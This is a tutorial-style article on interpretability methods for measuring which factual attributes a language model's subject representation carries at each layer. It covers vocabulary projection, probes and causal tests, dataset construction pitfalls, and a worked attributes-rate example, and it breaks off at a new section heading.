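# How to measure which attributes a language model's representation of a subject carries, layer by layer

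## What a subject representation is and what it means for it to carry an attribute

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of text such as part of a word. Many such models complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The prompt does not mention trumpets, so the fact has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have traced much of this recall to the vector that the network holds at the last token of the subject's name, partway through its layers. That vector is the subject representation. Researchers have several methods for finding which facts it carries at each layer, and these can give different results for the same vector, mostly because they measure different things.

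A fact has three parts. The subject is the entity the text names (Miles Davis), the relation is a property of the subject (the instrument he plays), and the attribute is the value of that property (trumpet). Some authors call the attribute the "object".

### One query through the network

Most models researchers study this way are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right through a stack of layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact form of the computation that omits bias terms and layer normalization (a rescaling step).

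A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose it cuts the query into four: "Miles", "Davis", "plays", "the". Rarer names break into more pieces, so that "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". An embedding matrix $E$ then supplies a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, $x_i^0$ for the token at position $i$. Each of the $L$ layers updates that vector by addition:

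$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer. This sublayer has several heads, and each head computes weights over positions and uses them to sum transformed copies of the states at those positions. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and works on each position separately.

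The vector $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, an output head $\delta$ multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\delta(x_i^L))$$

In the example, the model's answer comes from $p_4$, at "the". The last-subject position is 2, at "Davis", and the subject representation at layer $\ell$ is $x_2^{\ell}$.

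Unrolling the update shows why anyone would try to read an intermediate state at all:

$$x_2^{\ell} = x_2^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_2^k + m_2^k\right)$$

Every layer adds its output to a running sum in the same $d$-dimensional space, and the output head reads the final sum. We can therefore apply the head to the sum at an earlier layer, or remove a single term and see what disappears.

Not every model fits the formula. GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues analysed, runs its attention and MLP sublayers in parallel. This changes the MLP's input but not the form of the sum. Some newer designs do change the sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that widen the hidden state from one vector to several parallel streams and use learned matrices to mix the streams between layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a scheme in which each layer's input is a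 weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs. The standard design weights those outputs equally. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Anyone measuring such a model must first decide what "the hidden state after layer $\ell$" refers to.

### Why later words leave the subject representation unchanged

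In a decoder-only transformer, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A mask adds $-\infty$ to the attention score of every later position, which makes its attention weight exactly zero after the softmax.

The vector $x_2^{\ell}$ cannot depend on "plays the", as induction over layers shows. At layer 0, the vector at each position depends only on that position's token. Suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the vectors at positions 1 and 2 depend only on "Miles" and "Davis". In layer $\ell$, attention at these positions uses only those two vectors, and the MLP at each position uses only the vector at that position, so the results also depend only on "Miles" and "Davis". "Miles Davis plays the" and "Miles Davis was born in" therefore yield the same subject representation at every layer, up to rounding error.

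This makes measurement convenient, because one pass over the name is enough for every relation that might follow. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) notes that the model looks up facts at the subject before it has seen which relation the prompt asks about. To help with whatever comes next, the subject representation therefore has to hold information for many relations at once.

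The argument does not cover words that come before the name, which can also affect the subject's representation. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid or Juventus depending on the year. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name from a run with one year and put it into a run with another. In all four models they tested, which had seven to eight billion parameters, the swap raised the logit of the club that matched the first run's year and lowered that of the other club. A generic "year" component estimated from other subjects recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. The same caution applies to prompts that put the relation first, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the state at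 "Merkel" can already reflect the question.

### The account of recall behind the measurements

Most of this work starts from an account by Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 (the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on queries that the models answered correctly. They describe three steps. In the first, called enrichment, MLP sublayers in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the state at the last-subject position. Then information about the relation reaches the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers at that position extract from the subject representation the one attribute that the relation specifies. They observed this extraction in roughly 70% of predictions.

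Later work keeps the outline but complicates each part of it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) finds that in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, MLP updates at the subject still favour the subject's own attributes over those of other subjects. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the causal effects concentrate in early attention layers, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on MLPs. Extraction also looks less selective than the outline suggests. Chughtai and colleagues, working mainly on Pythia-2.8b, found some heads that extract a subject's attributes whatever the relation, so they promote "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads promote many countries, or many sports, almost regardless of the subject. The correct answer comes out on top because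 both kinds of head promote it and their contributions add up.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how early the subject's representation is enriched enough for the model to answer correctly. They froze the state at the subject's tokens after a given layer, copied it into all later layers at those positions, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the correct answer. On average that was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But when they kept the frozen state in the later layers and replaced the states in the earlier layers with those of a different subject, Llama lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases. Some of the information the model needs evidently leaves the subject's position before the frozen layer.

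### What "carry" can mean

Defining "carries the attribute" in terms of information is too weak to be useful. Under that definition, a state carries "trumpet" if knowing the state removes all doubt about the instrument. But the instrument is a function of the person, so any vector that distinguishes Miles Davis from everyone else would carry his instrument, his birthplace and his shoe size, including facts the model never learned. The vector would only need to identify him, and the attributes could come from a separate lookup table that maps people to facts.

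The claim that a representation carries an attribute is meaningful only if we specify the method used to read the attribute out and limit that method's power. A linear classifier that never saw Miles Davis in training cannot have memorised his instrument, so if it outputs "trumpet", the vector must contain information about trumpets (or about jazz trumpeters) in a form that generalises. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) applies this kind of test, using separate subjects for training and testing, and finds that attributes are linearly decodable at the last subject token in five language models. The signal is considerably weaker at the input embeddings than in middle and late layers, as we would expect if the layers in between add attribute information.

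The model's own components also read the subject representation. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's parameters already map one of the subject's tokens to the attribute. In such cases the head may supply part of the fact, and the subject representation need only identify the subject.

Four questions follow, and papers often run them together.

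| Term | Question | Test for Miles Davis and "trumpet" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected | Is the attribute among the top tokens when the output head reads the hidden state directly? | "trumpet" ranks high in $\delta(x_2^{\ell})$ |
| Decodable | Can a readout fitted on other subjects recover the attribute? | a function $g(x_2^{\ell})$, fitted on other musicians, returns "trumpet" |
| Stated | Does the model give the attribute when a prompt asks for it? | "trumpet" has the highest probability in $p_4$ |
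| Used | Does the model's answer depend on this encoding? | changing $x_2^{\ell}$ so that it encodes "guitar" changes the answer to "guitar" |

The attributes rate, a count of subject-related words among the top projected tokens, belongs to the first row. Probes, which are classifiers or regressions trained on hidden states, belong to the second. The last row requires a causal test, in which the experimenter changes the hidden state and checks whether the output changes.

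### An example where the answers differ

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, prompted GPT-J into errors about facts it otherwise got right. One prompt states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then begins the sentence a third time, and the model completes it with "Oslo". The researchers read the hidden state at the last mention of "England" with an affine map for the relation "capital city", which they had computed from the model's derivatives. Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the true attribute was the model's top output 2% of the time and the readout's top result 54% of the time. It was among the readout's top three results 71% of the time.

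So "London" is decodable at "England" even though the model does not output it. The encoding of London did not determine the output here, where the model copied from the context instead, but it could still do so with a truthful prompt. Whether a model uses an encoding depends on both the encoding and the prompt, so a causal test in one setting does not show whether the model uses the encoding in the other.

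A model can also correctly state an attribute that linear readouts fail to recover. In the same study, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time on that relation. A more flexible readout might do better. But someone who looked only at linear readouts of a company's name would wrongly conclude that the model cannot name its chief executive.

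Whether a model states an attribute depends on how one asks and how often. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models and trained a linear classifier on hidden states to score candidate answers. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in the 1,000 samples. Because the classifier reads the question together with a proposed answer, this shows that the model can recognise the answer, which is a weaker result than finding the answer in the hidden state at the subject's name alone.

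### Projected, decodable and used come apart too

A probe and the output head can give different results on the same vector because they can read different directions. Write $w_t$ and $w_g$ for the output head's rows for "trumpet" and "guitar". Leaving aside any bias term, the head scores "trumpet" above "guitar" for a vector $x$ exactly when $(w_t - w_g)\cdot x > 0$. Suppose the states of trumpeters and guitarists differ only along a direction $u$ that is orthogonal to $w_t - w_g$. A probe can learn $u$ from labelled examples and separate the two groups perfectly, while the head computes the same margin for both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives this explanation and shows a case in Pythia-6.9B where hidden states encode whether a sentence's grammatical subject is singular or plural before the model's readout expresses it.

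Factual recall shows the same gap. For cases where attention heads extracted the correct attribute, Geva and colleagues checked that attribute's rank in the projection of the subject representation. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. That is much better than chance but well outside the top 50 tokens they used for their attributes rate, though a few very poor ranks can inflate an average. The projection's top tokens included many words about the subject, but typically not the attribute the model was about to output.

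Depth readings also differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average layer at which freezing the subject's state preserves the answer is 4.6. *The Intrusion Pathway* measures how strongly each MLP update at the subject in the same model favours the subject's own attribute words when read through the output head. This value peaks at layer 30, excluding the final layer, where it is higher still. The results don't contradict each other because the experiments measure different quantities, but treating layer 30 as the depth at which the fact becomes available would be wrong by about 25 layers.

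A model can answer wrongly even when its output logits still carry the attribute. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the correct label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z-2$, respectively. The second logit is always lower, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, yet that logit determines $Z$ exactly. A probe on either the hidden state or the logits would identify $Z$ correctly in every case the model gets wrong.

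Some of the evidence that the information a probe can decode differs from the information a model uses comes from outside factual recall. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers trained to count objects. It finds that a probe can read the count accurately from some final-layer states that no longer affect the prediction, while some middle-layer states flip the prediction even though probes recover little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyses a probe for true and false statements in a language model and finds that the features most aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Selecting features by both alignment and activation strength flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting them by alignment alone.

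## Choosing the subjects, prompts, token position and attribute labels

Building a dataset for this measurement involves choosing which subjects to include, what text to put around each name, which token's hidden state to read and what to count as the right answer. A readout can score well on a badly built dataset without recovering anything about the people in it.

### The last token of the name

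The usual choice is the hidden state at the last token of the name, because it is the only position in the name where attention can reach all of the name's tokens. At "Piet", the first piece of "Pietro Mennea", attention can't yet reach the later tokens that identify which Pietro is meant.

Geva and colleagues tested the choice of the last subject token in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL with an attention knockout. They blocked attention from the prompt's final position to all but one of the subject's tokens. Keeping only the first or second-to-last token open typically lowered the probability of the model's prediction by 50 to 100%, while keeping only the last one open usually left the prediction unchanged.

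*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) supports the same conclusion in four newer models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 families. It took pairs of prompts that shared a relation but not a subject, such as the capitals of France and Japan, and patched the state at one subject's token into the other prompt. In early and middle layers, the output switched to the patched-in subject's answer in 90 to 100% of cases. In late layers it switched in only 2 to 4%, because the information needed for the answer had already reached the final position, so this failure doesn't show that the attribute has disappeared from the subject's state. The success in early layers confirms that the answer depends on the subject's position, but it doesn't show that the attribute is already there, since patching a one-token name at layer 0 amounts to changing the word in the prompt. The sample was also small, with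 83 cases, many of them about plurals or past tenses rather than facts.

### Keeping names out of the first position

The rule fails when the name's last token is also the first token of the input. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position damaged predictions whichever token was there. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 60% when the first position was included, and by at most 40% when it was left out. So up to a third of the subject's apparent effect may have come from the name's position.

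*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output doesn't mix several tokens, and it is larger and more consistent in direction than the output at other positions. MLP sublayers then amplify it into a vector with a very large norm (length) and almost the same direction for any text. In Llama 3.1 8B this takes two layers. The amplified part is so much larger than the rest of the state that almost no information about the token itself can be read from the state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that, from one particular layer onward, the first token's state has a direction that barely changes with the input.

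The distortion spans the layers where one would look for enrichment. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early sublayers add the extreme values, the residual sum carries them forward, and sublayers near the end cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values are added at layer 7 and cancelled at layers 35 and 36.

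Llama and Mistral models put a beginning-of-sequence marker before every text by default, so a name never comes first unless the marker is turned off. Qwen and Pythia models don't add one, so a prompt that opens with "France" puts the whole subject in the first position, where the representation is distorted. A name with several tokens is affected less directly because its last token comes later, but that token can attend to an undistorted representation of the name's first token only in the earliest layers.

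Putting something before the subject's name avoids the unusually large norms that can occur at the first position. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found such norms in Qwen3 8B and added a single newline to the start of the prompt. It also added the newline for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen3.8 27B.

### The text around the name

Rohweder and colleagues also compared eight prompts in Qwen3 8B. They used the entity lens, which passes the subject's state through a linear approximation of the model's later layers, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's own answers. The scores below are rank correlations, across 26 relations, between the lens's ranking of those answers and the faithfulness of a linear map fitted to each relation. Faithfulness is how often the map's top token matches the model's.

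| Prompt | Text before the name | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {} is | none | 0.24 |
| {} | none | 0.25 |
| {} is known for | none | 0.34 |
| {} can be described as | none | 0.43 |
| (newline) {} is known for | newline | 0.66 |
| Facts about {}: | words | 0.67 |
| Information about {}: | words | 0.70 |
| Entity: {} is known for | words | 0.73 |

Every prompt with something before the name scores higher than every prompt without it. Words after the name don't change the subject representation, so the first four prompts give the same vector. Their scores differ only because the entity lens also depends on the computation that follows the name. A vocabulary projection or a probe applied to the subject's state would give the same result for a bare name as for "{} is known for". Text before the name can change the vector, and a newline alone gives most of the gain. These results come from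 one model, and Rohweder and colleagues tried the variations after the original prompt had done badly, so the ranking among the last four rows means little.

When a readout does use the text after the name, the wording of that text also favours some attributes over others. "Known for" favours what makes a person notable, so a trumpeter's instrument fits it better than his gender, though the model may encode both equally well.

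A frame that names the relation first, such as "The nationality of {} is", instead measures what the state holds once the prompt has specified which attribute the model must output. Like the years in Niwa and colleagues' prompts, such a frame may alter the state, raising the reading for the requested attribute but not for the others. It also needs a separate pass for each relation and changes which word comes first. Geva and colleagues found that relation words had a larger effect, over more layers, when they came before the subject, which they attributed to the first position rather than to the relation. Comparing the two word orders therefore requires the same neutral prefix on both.

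The neutral frame with a short prefix is the better default for measuring which attributes the model retrieves from a name alone. Any description in the prefix would invalidate the measurement, since "the trumpeter Miles Davis" already states his occupation and instrument.

### Keeping only the facts the model gets right

Most studies first discard the facts that the model gets wrong. Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J from CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts. This filter makes a probe's failure easier to interpret. If the model can name Miles Davis's instrument but a probe can't find it in the subject's representation, either the probe is too weak or the fact enters the computation somewhere else. Without the filter, a third explanation is that the model never learned the fact.

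If we keep only the facts that the model answers correctly, the curve describes only those facts, which probably concern better-known people than the dataset as a whole. This filter also removes any subject whose representation encodes a value that the model doesn't output, which is one of the more interesting cases. Two models' curves may also differ because the models answer different facts correctly, so their subjects differ. Using only the facts that both models answer correctly fixes this but makes the sample even more selective.

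A correct answer also doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found 510 for which the model may have used a shortcut. The wording of the prompt alone favoured the answer in 335 of these, the person's name did in 155, and both did in 20. About 365 of the 1,209 facts were about subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Only 478 facts, or 40%, passed both checks.

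Some of the prompts were defective. One ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", which gives away "hockey" whoever the subject is. Eight contain the word "not", so the model gets credit for completing "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the" with "French". In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject's embeddings made the answer more probable.

It is safer to keep every subject, record whether the model answered correctly, and report the two groups separately.

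### The true value or the model's own answer

An attribute label can come from a reference source such as Wikidata or from the model's own answer. The right label is the true value for testing whether the model has learned facts about the world, and the model's answer for testing how well a readout captures the model's computation. If a model wrongly gives a Swiss author's nationality as German, a readout that returns "German" describes the model's state correctly, but scoring it against Wikidata would count it as a failure. Rohweder and colleagues score faithfulness against the model's top answer for this reason.

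The model's own answer is an imperfect label because it changes with the prompt, as when GPT-J called Oslo the capital of England. An answer that stays the same under several phrasings is a better label than the output of one prompt. Storing both the model's answer and the factually correct label takes little effort, and the cases where they disagree help distinguish a readout that follows the model from one that has learned the facts from its training labels.

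True labels also cause scoring errors, often because they are more specific than the question. For example, the reference data used by Saynova and colleagues list Haydn Bendall's origin as Essex, so exact matching counts GPT-2 XL's second-ranked completion, "England", as an error even though Essex is in England.

Some attributes have several values. South Africa has three capitals, and Rohweder and colleagues dropped it from one experiment for that reason, along with countries whose capital is contested. Many people have held more than one citizenship or played more than one instrument. Excluding such subjects keeps scoring simple but removes migrants from a nationality dataset. Accepting any correct value keeps them in, but makes a match by chance more likely for people with many values. Giving each value its own yes-or-no label suits a probe best, because the probe can then assign several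 values to the same subject.

The number of subjects per value also matters. In the data of Rohweder and colleagues, each continent has on average 189 landmarks. A linear map fitted to that relation matched the model's answer 92% of the time, although the entity lens placed the answer only around rank 270 for a typical landmark. There are only a few continents to distinguish. By contrast, almost every person has a different mother, and the map for that relation matched the model's answer 7% of the time. A probe trained to classify people by mother would have at most a few examples of each class, too few to learn from.

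### Weak first tokens

Many readouts return a single token, so researchers commonly shorten each attribute value to its first token. Geva and colleagues, for example, use "Wash" for "Washington". This works as long as different values have different first tokens.

The first token of a university's name often doesn't identify the university. Rohweder and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B, an open model, where 91 people had studied, and for 54 of them its answer began with "University". Of the 69 distinct universities in the dataset, 29 begin with that word. Standard scoring counts the token as correct, so a readout that returned "University" for everyone would appear to recover where people had studied. In six of the dataset's 47 relations, more than a quarter of the values share a first token with another value. The proportion is highest for mothers (61%) and fathers (58%).

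Comparing only first tokens can fail more completely when the attribute is a number. Olmo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every president's birth or election year was a space. The linear maps for both relations matched the model 100% of the time because the maps and the model both produced that space. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the match rates dropped to 74% and 79%. With the error left in, their main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

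### Names that belong to someone better known

The other common failure is that the model represents a different entity from the one in the dataset. Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition. Their data list Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens's top token for him was "whistlebl", which fits Thommessen, a Norwegian law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which they connect with the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens produced tokens related to machining, since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

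These diagnoses are guesses from a few tokens, and in Sobel's case an association with the surname would produce the same words without any particular rabbi being involved. Something similar does happen with invented names. Saynova and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the made-up names "Nina Schopenhauer" and "Roch Chagnon", and it predicted philosophy and anthropology as their fields, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

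A readout that returns "philosophy" here has read the state accurately. The error is in the dataset, whose labels are correct only if the model associates the name with the same person as Wikidata does. Different models may associate the same name with different people, so no dataset can be guaranteed to match every model.

### Separating recall from guesses: the PRISM recipe

Nationality is especially prone to shortcuts, because a name often suggests a country. Saynova and colleagues built PRISM, a procedure that sorts a particular model's completions by how the model probably produced them. The categories are ordinary text continuation, guesswork, shortcuts (which they call heuristics) and exact recall.

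One method for finding exact recall takes a subject whose popularity score, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, is above 1,000. It puts the name into several paraphrases of the query (seven for citizenship, such as "is a citizen of" and "holds a citizenship of") and collects the model's top three predictions for each. It discards wrong predictions and any that a shortcut could explain, then counts a fact as recalled if the same prediction survives in at least five paraphrases.

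Three filters look for shortcuts:

- The prediction overlaps with the name itself, as when a model places the invented city of Limanaga in "Lim".
- The prediction is among the top ten continuations of "[X] is a common name in the following country:" or of the same sentence about cities.
- The prediction is among the top ten when "He" or "She" replaces the name, which means that the wording suffices.

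The guesswork examples use obscure subjects and include only predictions that reach the top three for a single paraphrase. The shortcut examples use invented people whose names are confirmed to have no Wikidata entry, and include only confident predictions that exactly one filter explains. GPT-2 XL predicts that the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi is a citizen of Japan, evidently because of the name. It predicts that Balo Windhair is Canadian, which the wording of the prompt explains. For Thomas Ong, who is real, "Singapore" appears under all seven paraphrases and none of the filters explains it.

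The sorting changes the results of causal experiments. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for shortcuts. They don't explain why the fall was slight even for answers that came from the name, which the model must still get from somewhere.

PRISM's filters are strict, so the seven relations it used yielded only 191 recalled facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. The name filter shows only that a shortcut was available, so it excludes a Japanese novelist with a Japanese name however many facts about her the model can recall. The people who remain are disproportionately those whose names do not match their countries. All three filters still let through 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident completions about invented subjects, 790 of them about birthplace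 or citizenship. Because PRISM classifies what the model states, a probe trained on the resulting subjects can still learn to read nationality from names, and needs its own control.

### A checklist for a nationality dataset

Suppose the dataset holds a few thousand people from Wikidata with their countries of citizenship, and the model is Qwen3 8B.

1. Record every citizenship a person has held. Albert Einstein gets German, Swiss and American. Decide what to do with the Soviet Union before looking at any results.
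2. Count the people per country. If 40% are American, a readout that always returns "American" is right 40% of the time, and every accuracy needs that figure beside it.
3. Start each prompt with a newline and then the name. Leave out titles, since "Sir" and "Señor" both hint at a country.
4. Tokenize the whole prompt, not the name alone, and check that the chosen token ends where the name ends. Compare the norm of its state with that of the same name in mid-sentence. If it is many times larger, the first-position distortion is still there.
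5. Run the seven citizenship paraphrases and store the model's answers next to the Wikidata label, including the wrong ones.
6. List the first token of every country name. "South" may stand for South Korea or South Africa, and "United" for at least three countries. Score complete names, and fix in advance whether "Japan" and "Japanese" count as the same answer.
7. Run the name filter, but mark the people it catches instead of deleting them. Report results for both groups, and look separately at people whose citizenship differs from the one their name suggests, because a readout that relies on the name will get them wrong.
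8. Let the model continue "Here are some facts about {}. First," and compare the text with the person's Wikidata description. Where the model describes somebody else, the label belongs to the wrong person, and any score for that subject is meaningless.

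## Counting subject-related words in the vocabulary projection

The easiest way to read a subject representation is vocabulary projection, which uses the model's own output head and so needs no training or attribute labels. It applies the head to the state at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 as the "logit lens". When Geva and colleagues projected GPT-J's representation of the American football player Joe Montana at layer 22 of 28, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback", "throws" and "retired".

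Such lists are easy to read one at a time, but nobody can compare thousands of them across dozens of layers by eye. Human raters also tend to disagree about how closely two words are related, especially when they are different parts of speech. Geva and colleagues therefore used an automatic count called the attributes rate.

### The procedure

For a subject $s$ and a layer $\ell$, the measurement has four steps.

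1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the name, and store the hidden state at the last-subject position after layer $\ell$.
2. Pass that state through the model's final layer normalization and its output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Take the $k$ tokens with the highest scores and call this list $T_k^{\ell}(s)$. Geva and colleagues used $k = 50$. The softmax makes no difference here, since it preserves the order of the scores.
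4. Count how many of these tokens appear in $A_s$, a set of candidate words associated with the subject, and divide by $k$.

$$\mathrm{AR}_{\ell}(s) = \frac{|T_k^{\ell}(s) \cap A_s|}{k}$$

Coding errors are common in step 2. For GPT-2 and Llama models, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the last layer's state with the final normalization already applied, but returns the earlier states without it. Code that treats every layer alike will either normalize the last state twice or leave the others unnormalized, which may create a false jump or dip at the end of the curve.

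Geva and colleagues built the candidate set $A_s$ from the October 2021 edition of English Wikipedia. They retrieved 100 paragraphs for each subject with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by how often they contain the query's words and gives rarer words more weight. They then kept only the paragraphs that had the subject's exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section. Without this filter, a search for "2020 Summer Olympics" would also bring in paragraphs about the 2004 Games. An average of 58.1 paragraphs per subject remained in the GPT-2 XL data and 54.3 in the GPT-J data.

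They split the surviving paragraphs into tokens with each model's tokenizer and removed duplicates, stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and tokens shorter than three characters. This left an average of 1,154 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J.

This procedure doesn't check that a candidate is an attribute. If a paragraph about a hockey player mentions his opponent's home town, the town goes into the set. The length filter removes "'s" but keeps word fragments such as "ing" and "tion", which turn up in text about anyone. The subject's own name usually ends up in the set too, because the retained paragraphs contain it. For "iPod Classic", the published top tokens from GPT-2 XL at layers 35 and 40 include "iPod". Such a token shows only that the state still encodes the name, so the sets would be better without the name's tokens.

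### The 2023 results and a later rerun

Geva and colleagues measured the rate at four positions: the first subject token, the last subject token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers and came close to 50% in the upper ones, so about 25 of the top 50 tokens were in the candidate set. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rate at the other three positions.

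They also checked whether the words were present in the input embeddings, before any layer had run. The table gives their results and the rate for tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

| What supplies the 50 tokens | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random draw | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Mean of the name's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token embedding in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
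| Last-subject state, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The two embedding rows differ so much partly because the "best single token" row keeps the highest score among a name's four tokens. This gives a higher average than scoring one token fixed in advance, even if the four differ only by chance. Repetition of the name also inflates this row. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output head, so the embedding of "Rome" tends to project to "Rome" and its spelling variants. The upper layers still score well above the best single token in both models, so the layers do add words associated with the subject.

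Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, repeated the measurement on LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, and on ten versions of it trained to follow instructions. The rate peaked at about 30% and fell after layer 25. They suggest that different Wikipedia snippets and prompt templates explain the difference from the earlier result, but they couldn't check, because Geva and colleagues had not published their candidate sets.

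Their sets were larger, averaging 1,936 tokens per subject, because they came from 500 snippets instead of 100 paragraphs. LLaMA's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so a uniform random draw would match about 6% of the time. This higher chance rate should have raised their result, but it was lower. Set sizes also varied between subjects, with a spread of 1,036 around the average. The chance rate is 2.8% for a subject with 900 candidate tokens and 9.3% for one with 2,970. Subjects that Wikipedia covers at length tend to have larger sets, so they will score higher even when the readout contains nothing about them.

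All ten instruction-tuned versions had higher rates than the base model, which Fierro and colleagues take as evidence that instruction tuning improves the recall of attributes. But the base model's prompts put phrases such as "Everyone knows that" before the subject, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat format and put an instruction such as "Please finish the sentence." before it. Some of the difference may therefore come from the text before the subject rather than the tuning.

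### Mark Messier, scored by hand

Geva and colleagues published some of GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Mark Messier, a Canadian hockey player who won championships with the Edmonton Oilers and the New York Rangers and also played for the Vancouver Canucks. They left stopwords and word fragments out of the printed lists.

Suppose his candidate set contained only these 14 tokens, which are invented for this example: "hockey", "Hockey", "NHL", "Oilers", "Rangers", "Canucks", "Islanders", "Edmonton", "captain", "Stanley", "Canadian", "retirement", "final" and "jersey".

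| Layer | Published tokens that match | Published tokens that don't | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | final | Jr, Sr, era, Era, MP, JR, senior, Clarence, stars, Junior, High, Architects | 1/13 = 8% |
| 35 | Hockey, hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Oilers | Jr, Sr, Leafs, Montreal | 7/11 = 64% |
| 40 | NHL, Hockey, Canucks, hockey, Islanders, jersey, Oilers | Jr, Sr, retired, Toronto, Leafs | 7/12 = 58% |

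These percentages are much higher than a real measurement would give, because the printed lists are short and already cleaned. If the seven matches at layer 40 were the only ones in the full top 50, the rate would be 14%.

The single match at layer 25, "Final", is false. It is in the invented set because an article on Messier would mention the Stanley Cup final, but the other tokens at that layer ("era", "senior", "High") have nothing to do with hockey. "Islanders" is also a false match. The word is related to Messier because the New York Islanders are a hockey team, but he never played for them.

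At layer 40, the count misses the fact that Messier has retired. The token "retired" is among the top tokens, but the invented set contains only the form "retirement". Because of misses like this, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* matches words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling. The count also treats "Hockey" and "hockey" as two matches for one fact.

"Jr" and "Sr" appear at all three layers but can never match because they have only two characters. Both often follow a man's name in English text, and the output head normally predicts the next token. The projection at the last-subject position therefore mixes words about the subject with words likely to follow the name, and both compete for the same 50 places.

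Layers 35 and 40 have the same number of matches, but "Rangers" has dropped out of the printed list and "jersey" has come in. The counts alone don't show this change.

### Another subject's words as the baseline

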